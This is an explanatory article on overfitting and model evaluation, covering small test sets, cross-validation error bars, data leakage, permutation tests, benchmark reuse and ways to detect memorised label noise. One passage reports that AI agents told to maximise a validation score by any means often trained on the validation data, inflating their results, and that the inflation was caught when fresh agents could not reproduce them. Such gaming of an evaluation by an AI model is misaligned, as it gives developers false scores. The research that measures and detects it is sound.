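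### Why loss can rise while accuracy improves

Growing overconfidence can explain results like those of Soudry and colleagues, whose network's validation loss rose while its error fell. Suppose a two-class network gives every answer with 85% confidence and is right 85% of the time. Its average loss is 0.42. After more training, it is right 88% of the time but gives every answer with 99% confidence. Each wrong answer now has a loss of −ln 0.01 = 4.6, and the average loss has risen to 0.56.

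*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into calibration error, which comes from over- or underconfidence, and refinement error, which remains after the best possible correction of the confidence. Temperature scaling is a simple correction. It multiplies the logarithms of all the probabilities by one number, fitted on held-out data, then converts the results back to probabilities that sum to 1. This keeps the labels in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. In the example, multiplying by 0.43 lowers the confidence from 99% to 88% and the loss from 0.56 to 0.37. Once its confidence is corrected, the later network is therefore better than the earlier one in both accuracy and loss.

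When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, calibration error and refinement error reached their lowest points at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest validation loss minimised neither. They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, which gave lower test loss across several architectures and types of data.

Stopping training when the model's confidence is most accurate is a worse idea. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), a ResNet-50 selected for its calibration on validation data was better calibrated on test data but had a significantly higher test error. In the same experiments, the loss on misclassified test images rose steeply after epoch 150, which is consistent with growing overconfidence.

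### The arithmetic of small test sets

If a network's true accuracy is p, its score on n independent test examples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model scores 80% on 100 held-out examples, the standard error of its accuracy is 4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, or ±8 points. With 1,000 examples and the same accuracy, it is ±2.5 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many examples.

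Testing two networks on the same examples makes them easier to compare, because only the examples on which they disagree matter. Suppose one network gets 82 of 100 right and the other 78, and they disagree on ten, of which the first gets seven right. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 34% of the time, so the four-point lead is weak evidence that the first is better.

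Wrong labels in the test set also obscure differences between networks. If 10% of labels in a two-class test set are flipped at random, a network with a true accuracy of 80% will score about 74%, and its five-point lead over another network will shrink to about four points.

The more models a developer tries, the more luck raises the best score. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. If 20 models are all 80% accurate and each has its own test set of 100 examples, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the best score will be about 87.5% on average. With 100 such models, the best score will be about 90%.

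Models tested on the same examples tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect of luck. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, luck raises the best of 20 scores by about 3.7 points on average, half as much as if the scores were independent. Choosing the lucky model does no harm in this example, because all 20 are equally good, but its reported score is too high.

### Cross-validation and its error bars

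A single split of a small dataset wastes examples. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into k parts, or folds, trains k models, each with a different fold held out for testing, and averages their scores. Each example is used once to test a model that did not train on it.

The highest score among several settings is still partly due to luck. Nested cross-validation removes this bias by choosing the setting separately within each outer training set. With five outer folds, the developer uses an inner cross-validation on four-fifths of the data to choose a setting, retrains with it on that same four-fifths and tests on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fold. With five inner folds and 20 settings, this takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 training runs. The outer folds may choose different settings, so the average score measures the procedure rather than any one model.

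Scores from different cross-validation folds are not independent. With five folds, any two training sets share three-quarters of their examples. Repeated random splits also reuse test examples. If a developer makes 50 random splits of 100 examples and treats the scores as independent, the calculated error bar will be about seven times smaller than for a single split, even though there are still only 100 examples.

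Varoquaux (2017) measured how misleading such error bars can be in *Cross-validation failure*. In each of 1,000 simulations, he cross-validated a linear classifier with a true accuracy of about 75% and compared the result with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. The table shows the error bars calculated from the spread between folds or splits alongside the actual errors, in percentage points. The error bars are meant to cover 90% of cases, so 95% intervals would be wider.

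| Examples | Leave-one-out, calculated | Leave-one-out, actual | 50 random splits, calculated | 50 random splits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

Random splits were slightly more accurate than leave-one-out but overstated their precision far more. Varoquaux found that the actual errors in the accuracy estimates were almost the same for a classifier that used the known rule behind the data and needed no training. The uncertainty therefore comes mainly from the small number of test examples, and splitting the data differently cannot remove it. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulation to a score based on ranking and also found that the error bars were often too narrow.

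Varoquaux also showed how selection luck arises in brain imaging, where the median sample in 642 studies was 89. He took scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every other session so that the scans should no longer predict them. Nearly 50 standard combinations of classifier and preprocessing scored between 44% and 52% on all 12 sessions. On only four sessions, one combination scored 71%. A researcher who tried them all on those four sessions and published the best would have reported a strong result even though the labels carried no signal.

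Choosing by a noisy score can also lead to a worse model. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed seven collections of tuning runs, in which developers try different settings and keep the one with the best validation score. They measured how much of the possible improvement each search lost by replacing an earlier choice that was truly better. If test error fell from 20% to 15% during the search but the final choice had 16%, the search lost a fifth of the improvement.

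About 60% of searches lost nothing, and 70% lost less than a tenth. In about 10%, the final setting was worse than the starting one. These figures varied widely between collections and exclude searches in which tuning barely improved test performance. Schneider and colleagues consider small datasets a particular concern. One remedy they discuss is to draw new validation splits for each setting, so that no setting can benefit from the same lucky split throughout. In Lévesque's earlier study of 118 datasets, this improved the final models, while setting aside another part of the data for the final choice made them worse.

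Using more cross-validation folds can also help in choosing a model. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* found that, on 15 datasets with noisy labels, 5-fold cross-validation chose better models than 2-fold cross-validation or a single validation set. In the same tests, a measure that needs no held-out labels did about as well as 5-fold cross-validation.

### How test data leak into training

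All these calculations assume that the test examples had no influence on training. Duplicates are the simplest way this assumption can fail. If a tenth of the test photographs also appear in the training set, a network that gets 75% of new photographs right and has memorised all the duplicates will score 77.5%.

Repeated scans of the same patients cause larger errors. Suppose 100 patients have ten scans each, and a random fifth of the scans becomes the test set. The chance that a test patient has no scans in the training set is about one in two million. A network that recognises each patient's anatomy and repeats the diagnosis it memorised could score almost 100% without learning anything about the disease. Varoquaux therefore advises keeping all of a person's sessions on the same side of the split.

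Splitting by patient also gives a more realistic sample size. Suppose 20 test patients have ten scans each, and the network gets either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong. At 80% accuracy, the 95% interval is ±18 percentage points, compared with ±6 for 200 independent scans.

Preprocessing can also leak labels. Suppose a developer has 20 examples with 1,000 irrelevant features, like the coin flips in the first section, and uses all 20 labels to pick the most predictive feature before starting cross-validation. The best feature, or its opposite, usually matches at least 17 labels, so the cross-validated accuracy is 85% or more. On new examples the accuracy is 50%. The developer should have chosen the feature separately within each training set.

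A milder leak occurred in the first version of the learning-curve database. According to Yan and colleagues, its creators fitted the step that fills in missing values to the whole dataset, including the test examples. This leaks information about the inputs but not the labels. Yan and colleagues consider it acceptable for choosing quickly between models on a dataset that is already complete, but not for estimating how much data a task needs, because a model trained on 50 examples would then benefit from information in all the others. They published versions of the new database with and without the leak.

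### The label-permutation test

A permutation test shows whether a score is higher than a developer could expect if the labels had nothing to do with the inputs. It works as follows:

1. Run the whole procedure, including preprocessing, tuning and cross-validation, and record the held-out score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, leaving the inputs unchanged.
3. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled labels, training from scratch, and record the new score.
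4. Repeat the shuffling and retraining B times, and count the number b of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one.
5. Calculate the p-value, (b + 1)/(B + 1).

If three of 99 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The lowest p-value possible with 99 shuffles is 0.01. This permutation test uses only held-out scores, whereas random-label training measures a network's capacity by how well it fits shuffled labels.

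The main advantage of a permutation test is that the shuffled runs use the same overlapping folds as the real run and are as likely to select a feature by luck. In the example with 1,000 irrelevant features, about nine in ten shuffles would produce a feature that matches at least 17 of the 20 labels. A real score of 17 out of 20 would therefore have a p-value of about 0.9, which correctly shows no evidence of a signal. But if the developer kept the original feature and shuffled the labels only afterwards, the p-value would be below 0.01.

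Varoquaux recommends the test for small samples, but he estimated from a literature search that only about 15% of studies that decode brain scans used it. Computing time is an obstacle for deep networks, since repeating the nested procedure above for 99 shuffles would take about 50,000 training runs.

A low p-value is evidence that inputs and labels are related in some way, but it does not show that the model is accurate or well fitted. A network that gets 60 of 100 test examples right in a balanced two-class task has a p-value of about 0.03, even if a simpler model would have got 80 right. A high p-value does not prove that there is no signal, because the sample may be too small to detect it.

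The test also misses some leaks. Shuffling individual labels gives different labels to duplicates and to scans of the same patient, so memorising them no longer helps. The leak therefore raises only the real score, which makes the p-value too low. When each patient has one diagnosis, shuffling diagnoses between patients, so that all of a patient's scans still share a label, avoids this problem. Even this shuffling would not expose a shortcut such as the hospital cues in the pneumonia study, because those cues did predict the labels in that dataset.

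### How much damage has test-set reuse done?

Researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, which could have inflated the scores. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The new sets had 2,000 and 10,000 images respectively, so chance alone could explain only about a point of the drop.

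The pattern of the accuracy drops suggests that test-set reuse was not the main cause. Each extra percentage point on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with 1.7 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test set went with 1.1. If later models had improved mostly by adapting to the old images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder, and when they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. The comparison can't rule out a small benefit from reuse that all the models shared.

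Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test set during the competition, while a private part is used for the final ranking. In most competitions, both parts are random samples of the same data. Although some competitions received thousands of submissions, with a maximum of about 35,000, any overfitting to the public part typically raised public scores by less than one percentage point.

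Individual teams can still mislead themselves. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition to detect the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. That team finished first in the public ranking but eighth in the private one.

The exceptions Roelofs and colleagues found matter most for small datasets. Of the five accuracy competitions with large gaps between public and private scores, three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples. A fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and the fifth did not split its data randomly. Noise alone can produce such gaps, so Roelofs and colleagues did not count them as overfitting through test-set reuse. They suggest at least 10,000 test examples as protection, far more than most small-data projects have in total.

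In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much choosing hyperparameters by test score raises reported accuracy. They trained 36,000 models and, in each search over 30 random settings, compared the setting with the best validation score to the one with the best test score. On CIFAR-10, choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, and both methods chose the same setting in 48% of searches. On MRPC, a language task with 4,076 examples in total, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points.

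Fregonara and colleagues found that the rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set, and they argue that researchers should be able to do this if they report it openly. But their results also show that tuning only some models this way can change which one ranks first. On MRPC, the best model scored 86.2% and the runner-up 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data. Tuning only the runner-up on the test data would have raised its score to 87.1% and put it first. The experiment also covers only one random search at a time, and a person or program that learns from each score might overfit more.

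In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks. The agents made up to several hundred attempts per run and saw a validation score after each one. Validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout. The agents did as well when they were told only whether each model beat the previous best. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt proposed a similar restriction for competitions.

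Such limited feedback makes a guarantee possible because a search can adapt to only so many sequences of answers. For the seventh record score in a search of 50 attempts with 5,000 validation examples, the validation accuracy is within 4.7 points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. With 100 validation examples, the margin grows to 33 points, which is almost useless.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one, often because the agents had trained on the validation data. The researchers could detect the overfitting by giving a new agent a description of the method, at most 128 tokens long, but not the validation data. The new agent failed to reproduce the score for every one of those 38 checkpoints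 and for only six of the other 64.

Reusing a test set may be riskier when a benchmark reports many scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, note that a single ranking reveals little if developers respond only to new records, but with several criteria, many more submissions can be the best at something. They proved that the test-set size needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the number of criteria is fixed, but with the square root of the number of submissions if there are enough criteria. They also tested deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, using thousands of submissions. The attacker's final entry came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials with detailed feedback, compared with 49% when the benchmark revealed only record overall scores. The paper leaves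 open how often this happens in ordinary development.

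## Which measurements of the model itself show that it has fitted noise?

A developer can deliberately add wrong labels to a training set and count how many the model reproduces. This count is the most direct evidence of fitted noise, but it does not measure how much the noise affects predictions on new data. To measure that effect, the developer can compare models trained on separate samples. Several measurements inside a single model also change as it fits wrong labels, but most need calibration, and there is little evidence that they can be used to distinguish a wrong label from a rare valid example.

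### Corrupting some labels on purpose

Suppose a developer replaces 20% of the labels in a correctly labelled ten-class training set with labels drawn evenly from all ten classes. A tenth of the new labels will be right by chance, so 18% of the examples will be mislabelled. A model that has learned only the true classes can match at most about 82% of the given labels. Any training accuracy above that level comes from fitting noise.

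A training accuracy below 82%, the share of correct labels, does not rule out fitted noise. A model that matches 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones has a training accuracy of 0.82 × 90% + 0.18 × 30% = 79%. Because the developer knows which labels are wrong, it is better to measure the memorised fraction, which is the share of wrong labels that the model reproduces.

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a plain network with two hidden layers on MNIST after changing some of the labels to other digits.

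| Wrong labels | Training accuracy, epoch 5 | Training accuracy, epoch 200 | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy, epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79.0% | 99.2% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 59.1% | 98.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 39.3% | 97.9% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 96.3% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, training accuracy was close to the share of correct labels. With 20% wrong labels, the network still gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. It reproduced half of the wrong labels by about epoch 18 and 98% by the end of training. Final test error rose roughly in line with the share of wrong labels, matching the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues found.

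A model also reproduces some wrong labels through ordinary mistakes, especially if the wrong labels follow a pattern. When Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of the labels to the next digit, the network reproduced 21.0% of the wrong labels after one epoch. But it was also mistaking digits for the next one on correctly labelled images, and these mistakes alone would have reproduced 19.4% of the wrong labels. The corrected memorised fraction is (0.210 − 0.194)/(1 − 0.194), or about 2%.

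The replacement labels should come from all the classes, including the true one. When every training label was a wrong digit, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned which digit each image was not. When the labels were drawn evenly from all ten digits, test accuracy was 10.1%.

On a small dataset, the count of memorised labels is imprecise. Randomising 20% of 200 labels produces about 36 wrong ones, so a memorised fraction of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The test also doesn't measure sampling noise, and it evaluates the training procedure rather than the model a developer will use, since the model trained on corrupted labels would be discarded.

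A related test measures how far training accuracy falls after wrong labels are added. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) found in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* that it did not predict memorisation when the original labels were already noisy.

### An information budget

Baygorrea and Gomes also measured memorisation in a way that needs no correction for chance matches. Let X be the input, Y the true label, Ỹ the given label and Ŷ the model's answer. The information that the answers carry about the training inputs splits into three parts:

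I(X; Ŷ) = I(Ŷ; Y) + I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) + I(Ŷ; X | Y, Ỹ).

I(Ŷ; Y) measures how much information the model's predictions (Ŷ) carry about the true labels (Y). I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) measures memorisation: the information the predictions carry about the given labels (Ỹ) when the true labels are already known. The last part covers differences in the predictions for images that have the same true label and the same given label.

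The memorisation part should be zero if the model has not fitted the noise, however many ordinary mistakes the model makes. In the run where 40% of labels were moved to the next digit, it was 0.3% of its maximum after one epoch. When 20% of labels were wrong and spread over the other digits, it ended at about 94% of its maximum on the training images. On test images with newly drawn wrong labels, it stayed at about 3% or less, which is consistent with the small upward bias of such estimates.

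The budget added little in practice, because its memorisation part correlated almost perfectly with the memorised fraction (0.993). Both measurements require the true labels. The budget can also be misleading if labelling mistakes depend on the image. For example, if annotators often label badly written fours as nines, a network can learn that pattern from other examples, and the budget will count it as memorisation.

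### Disagreement and expressed information

Measuring the disagreement between separately trained models requires no labels beyond those used for training. Attri and Guth found high disagreement between networks they trained on random labels. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues reported that the disagreement between two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds is close to their test error. They proved that disagreement and test error are equal on average if the confidence of an ensemble of such networks is accurate, meaning that a label with 70% of the networks' votes is right 70% of the time.

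*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) shows that disagreement between models is better understood as a measure of excess risk. If a method always gives the best possible answer, its models never disagree, but their error still equals the Bayes risk.

Nikolaou proposes a closely related measure, expressed information. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample, and recording its answers to one new input x. If q_k is the share of models that answer k, the expressed information is the entropy of the answers:

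V(x) = −Σ q_k log₂ q_k.

V is zero if every model gives the same answer. If 90% give one answer and 10% give another, V is 0.47 bits, and two randomly chosen models disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Suppose the usual answer is the best one and matches the noisy label 80% of the time, while the other answer matches it 20% of the time. The 10% of models that give the other answer add 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 percentage points of excess risk.

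Nikolaou compared several methods on an artificial task with 4,096 training examples and a Bayes risk of 15%. One input feature determined the best answer, and 16 others were irrelevant. All the methods in the table fitted the noisy training labels almost perfectly.

| Method | Test error | Excess risk | Disagreement, separate samples | Disagreement, seeds only | V (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
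| Memorise and smooth | 15.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.005 |
| Random forest | 15.4% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.033 |
| Boosted trees | 21.3% | 6.3% | 17.0% | 8.0% | 0.360 |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.3% | 12.4% | 29.5% | 0% | 0.593 |
| Full decision tree | 28.0% | 13.0% | 30.6% | 10.3% | 0.613 |

Disagreement between models trained on separate samples was fairly close to test error for the three worst methods, but almost zero for the two best, whose test error was still about 15%. Changing only the seed is not enough, as the nearest-neighbour rule shows. The rule involves no random choices, so copies trained on the same data always agree, even though its excess risk is 12.4 points.

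As the training set grew from 256 to 4,096 examples, the excess risk of a network with 512 hidden units rose from 5.1 to 7.5 points, and its expressed information rose from 0.35 to 0.47 bits.

### Why equal storage does unequal harm

All models that fit the same training labels exactly store the same amount of label noise, whichever method trained them. Running such a model on the training inputs recovers every label. The model must therefore contain all the information about the labels that the inputs don't provide, which for n examples is n times the entropy of a label given its input.

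With the 20% random labels described above, each label is correct with probability 0.82 and takes each of the nine wrong values with probability 0.02. Each label therefore has an entropy of −0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 9 × 0.02 log₂ 0.02 = 1.25 bits. A model that fits 1,000 such examples exactly stores 1,250 bits of noise, whether it is a nearest-neighbour classifier or a deep network.

The harm depends on when the model uses the labels it has memorised. The "memorise and smooth" method in the table returns a memorised label only if a new input is identical to a training input. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among all training examples with the same value of the relevant feature, so a few wrong labels rarely change the result. The nearest-neighbour rule uses a single stored label for every prediction. Both methods have a memorised fraction of 100%, so this measurement cannot distinguish which one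 predicts better.

### Choosing a model without held-out labels

Nikolaou then used expressed information to choose among six models on 15 real datasets of at most 2,000 examples. All six were flexible enough to fit noisy labels, but only one was a neural network. Testing each dataset with three kinds of added label noise, five times each, gave 225 cases.

The method trains each candidate once on each of two disjoint halves of the data and compares the two resulting models on unlabelled inputs. With two models, V at each input depends only on whether they agree, so the method amounts to choosing the candidate whose two models disagree least.

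When Nikolaou chose a candidate by expressed information, its error was on average 0.55 percentage points above that of the best candidate, a gap known as regret. This was 60% lower than the regret of 1.36 points from choosing by accuracy on a held-out fifth of the data. Regret was 0.98 points with two-fold cross-validation and 0.56 with five-fold, but five-fold took four times as much computing as expressed information.

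The method fails if some candidates are too simple, because a model that labels everything "cat" always makes the same predictions as its copies. When Nikolaou added less flexible candidates, bringing the total to 19, the regret rose to 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation.

It also misses errors that all the candidates share. Suppose 30% of healthy patients are wrongly recorded as ill, while every ill patient is recorded correctly. A model that learns these records well will predict illness for anyone whose true risk is above 29% (0.2/0.7), instead of 50%. Every flexible model will learn the same wrong threshold, so they will agree. Validation data with the same mistakes would not reveal the problem either. When the noise affected some classes more than others, regret was 1.21 points, against 1.00 for five-fold cross-validation.

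The training sets must not overlap. In five-fold cross-validation, each wrong label appears in four of the five training sets, so most of the models fit it and agree with each other. Calculating V from those five models gave a regret of 1.01 points, almost twice the regret with models trained on separate halves of the data, although the difference could be due to chance. Using separate halves has a drawback on a small dataset, since each model learns from only half the examples.

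### Adding a layer or taking a trial step

Measurements on a single model do not require splitting the data. Becker and colleagues trained an extra output layer to predict random labels. Its accuracy measures how well the network's features identify individual examples. On ImageNet, this accuracy started to rise shortly before training and test accuracy began to diverge, at around epoch 20.

Becker and colleagues checked whether the layer had scored badly at first only because it had not trained for long. They froze the network after each epoch and trained a new layer from scratch, and accuracy was still low with the features from early epochs. When they attached layers at different depths, accuracy was almost zero after the first block and much higher after later ones. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than fully confident, each reduced the layer's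 accuracy in a convolutional network on CIFAR-100.

This method is unsuitable for very small datasets because a linear layer with 768 input features can usually fit any two-class labels for 769 examples, even if the features are random. A perfect score on a few hundred images would therefore be no evidence of what the network had memorised. On larger datasets, a high score shows that the features identify examples, but not that the network has fitted wrong labels.

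Forouzesh and colleagues measured how easily a network fits new wrong labels. They took a GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, that had been trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels and gave it a photograph of a deer labelled "cat". It needed 99 training steps to fit the wrong label. Another GoogLeNet, trained with 50% label noise, needed only two.

Their measure, susceptibility, needs just one step each time. A copy of the network takes a single training step on a small batch of inputs with random labels, and the measure records how much the loss on that batch falls. The original network stays unchanged. The susceptibility at epoch t is the average fall so far:

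ζ(t) = (1/t) Σ [loss before the step − loss after it].

The inputs used to measure susceptibility can be unlabelled or come from the training set. Across many convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility correlated with accuracy on the mislabelled training examples at 0.88. A network that learns nothing can also have low susceptibility, so Forouzesh and colleagues selected networks with both low susceptibility and high training accuracy. These averaged 76.2% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 77.9% for networks selected using the true labels. Susceptibility is hard to compare between networks with different learning rates, because the size of the step used to measure it depends on the learning rate.

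*Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping* (2021) uses only ordinary training batches to measure gradient disparity, the distance ‖g₁ − g₂‖ between the gradients of two batches. Chatterjee and Zielinski's account of shared gradients implies that this distance should grow once the network starts fitting individual examples. On MRNet, a small collection of knee scans, stopping by gradient disparity improved predictions by at least 1% compared with five-fold cross-validation. Gradient disparity was also a more accurate guide than validation loss when labels were noisy. But it depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction. Two gradients at right angles are 1.41 apart if each has length 1, but only 0.14 apart if each has length 0.1.

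A simple signal that a model has started to fit noise is the number of training examples whose predicted label changes from one epoch to the next. Label Wave, a method Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, stops training when this number reaches its first minimum. Baygorrea and Gomes tested it with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong. Its best configuration lost 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points of test accuracy compared with stopping at the best epoch. Waiting for the training loss to level off lost 12 to 65 points.

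Statistical complexity, which combines the entropy of a prediction with its distance from an even spread over the classes, was less successful. Stopping training at its peak worked well with up to 40% wrong labels, but lost 31 points with 60%.

### The spectrum of the gradients

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measured how many directions the gradients of individual examples cover. For each example, they calculated the gradient of the loss for the last layer only. This gradient combines the error in the predicted probabilities with the features that the last layer receives. After subtracting the average gradient, they calculated how much the gradients vary along each of their main directions. If p_k is the share of the total variation in direction k, the effective rank is

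exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k).

Four directions with equal shares of the variation give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Examples that follow a shared pattern concentrate the variation in a few directions, and wrong labels add variation in weaker ones.

Bathula and Joshi trained networks on 20,000 CIFAR images with half of the labels wrong. Effective rank rose as the networks began to fit the wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it peaked at about 29 with correct labels, 63 with 20% wrong labels and 97 with 60%. A developer who sees a peak of 63 on a new dataset can interpret it only by comparing it with similar runs at known noise levels.

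They also calculated how much the effective rank would fall without each example. Among the 100 examples with the largest effect, the share of mislabelled ones ranged from 69% for a vision transformer to 96% for a small convolutional network, compared with about 50% expected by chance. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with real annotators' mistakes, the share was 94%, compared with 40% of all the examples tested.

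The rest of the ranking was much less reliable. In the experiments with artificial noise, a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranked above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one only 60% to 81% of the time. The signal also weakens after the network has fitted the noise, and one can recognise the peak only afterwards. In some settings, the loss on each example separated wrong labels from correct ones better.

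### The spectrum of the weights

Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, looked for signs of noise in the trained weights. For an m by n weight matrix W, Loftus calculated the eigenvalues of WᵀW/m and their tail index, which describes how quickly the largest tenth thin out. A low index means a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. Learning a rule concentrates the changes to the weights in a few directions, while memorising random labels spreads them over many. In the first layer of a plain network trained on MNIST, the index was 2.1 with real labels and 3.5 with shuffled ones.

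Loftus trained this network at 21 noise levels, with three seeds at each. The tail index of a middle layer explained 98% of the variation in test accuracy between noise levels, when each level's accuracy was predicted using only the other levels. The best measure of overall weight size explained 15%.

The result did not hold across 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, all with correct labels. The tail index explained only 17% of the variation among them. A developer comparing two networks with different settings could therefore mistake a change in weight decay for a change in label quality.

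To estimate the noise in a new dataset, Loftus first measured the index in networks trained at five known noise levels. On CIFAR-10N, the estimate was off by 3 percentage points when about 9% of the labels were wrong and by 9 points when about 40% were. This calibration requires a correctly labelled version of similar data, which a small project may not have. The layer must have at least 50 eigenvalues, so the method does not work if a developer trains only a ten-class output layer on a frozen network. The method estimates the noise in the whole dataset and cannot identify which examples are mislabelled.

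### Wrong labels and rare examples

The loss on each training example in the first few epochs is often the best way to find wrong labels, because the network has seldom fitted them by then. Baygorrea and Gomes found that when 20% to 80% of MNIST labels were wrong, a mislabelled digit had a higher average loss over the first ten epochs than a correctly labelled one 98% to 99.9% of the time. Over 50 epochs, the figure for 80% wrong labels dropped to 72%, because the network had begun to fit them.

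A rare valid example can also have a high early loss, because few other examples help the network predict its label. Suppose a dataset has 900 typical examples, 50 rare valid ones and 50 mislabelled ones. Suppose also that every rare or mislabelled example has a higher early loss than any typical one, but that the loss does not separate the rare examples from the mislabelled ones. A randomly chosen mislabelled example will still have a higher loss than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one (900 + 25)/950 ≈ 97% of the time. But deleting the 100 examples with the highest loss would also remove all the rare valid ones.

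| Measurement | What it needs | Main result | What can mislead it | Ranks individual examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised fraction | Retraining with known wrong labels | 98% of wrong labels fitted by epoch 200 | Chance matches, existing mistakes | Only those with known true labels |
| Information budget | True and given labels | 0.993 correlation with memorised fraction | Mistakes that depend on the input | No |
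| Disagreement, expressed information | Models from separate samples, unlabelled inputs | 60% less regret than a held-out set | Simple models, shared errors | No |
| Random-label layer | An extra layer and random labels | About 70% accuracy on ImageNet | Few examples compared with features | Yes, but not by whether the label is wrong |
| Susceptibility | A trial step on random labels | 0.88 correlation with fitted wrong labels | Different learning rates | No |
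| Gradient disparity | Gradients of two batches | At least 1% better on knee scans | Changes in gradient size | No |
| Effective rank of gradients | A gradient for each example, near the peak | 69% to 96% of top 100 mislabelled | Measuring too late | Yes |
| Weight spectrum | Similar runs at known noise levels | 98% of variation between noise levels | Changes in training settings | No |
| Early loss | Loss on each example in the first epochs | Ranks wrong labels higher 98% to 99.9% of the time | Rare valid examples | Yes |

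Of the measurements that rank examples, only effective rank has been tested directly on whether it distinguishes mislabelled examples from difficult ones with correct labels. Bathula and Joshi compared the correctly labelled images on which ResNet-18 had the highest loss with mislabelled images it had already fitted. Removing a fitted wrong label lowered the effective rank by 0.075 on average, while removing a difficult correct one made almost no difference.

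This is promising but not conclusive. High loss is only a rough sign that an example is rare, and the difficult images were ones the network had not yet fitted. A rare valid image that it had already memorised would have had a low loss and been counted as normal. The comparison therefore leaves out the case that matters most for Feldman's argument. The memorisation score does not help either, because it can be high for both mislabelled and rare valid examples. For now, these rankings are useful for deciding which labels a person should check first, but not for deleting examples automatically.
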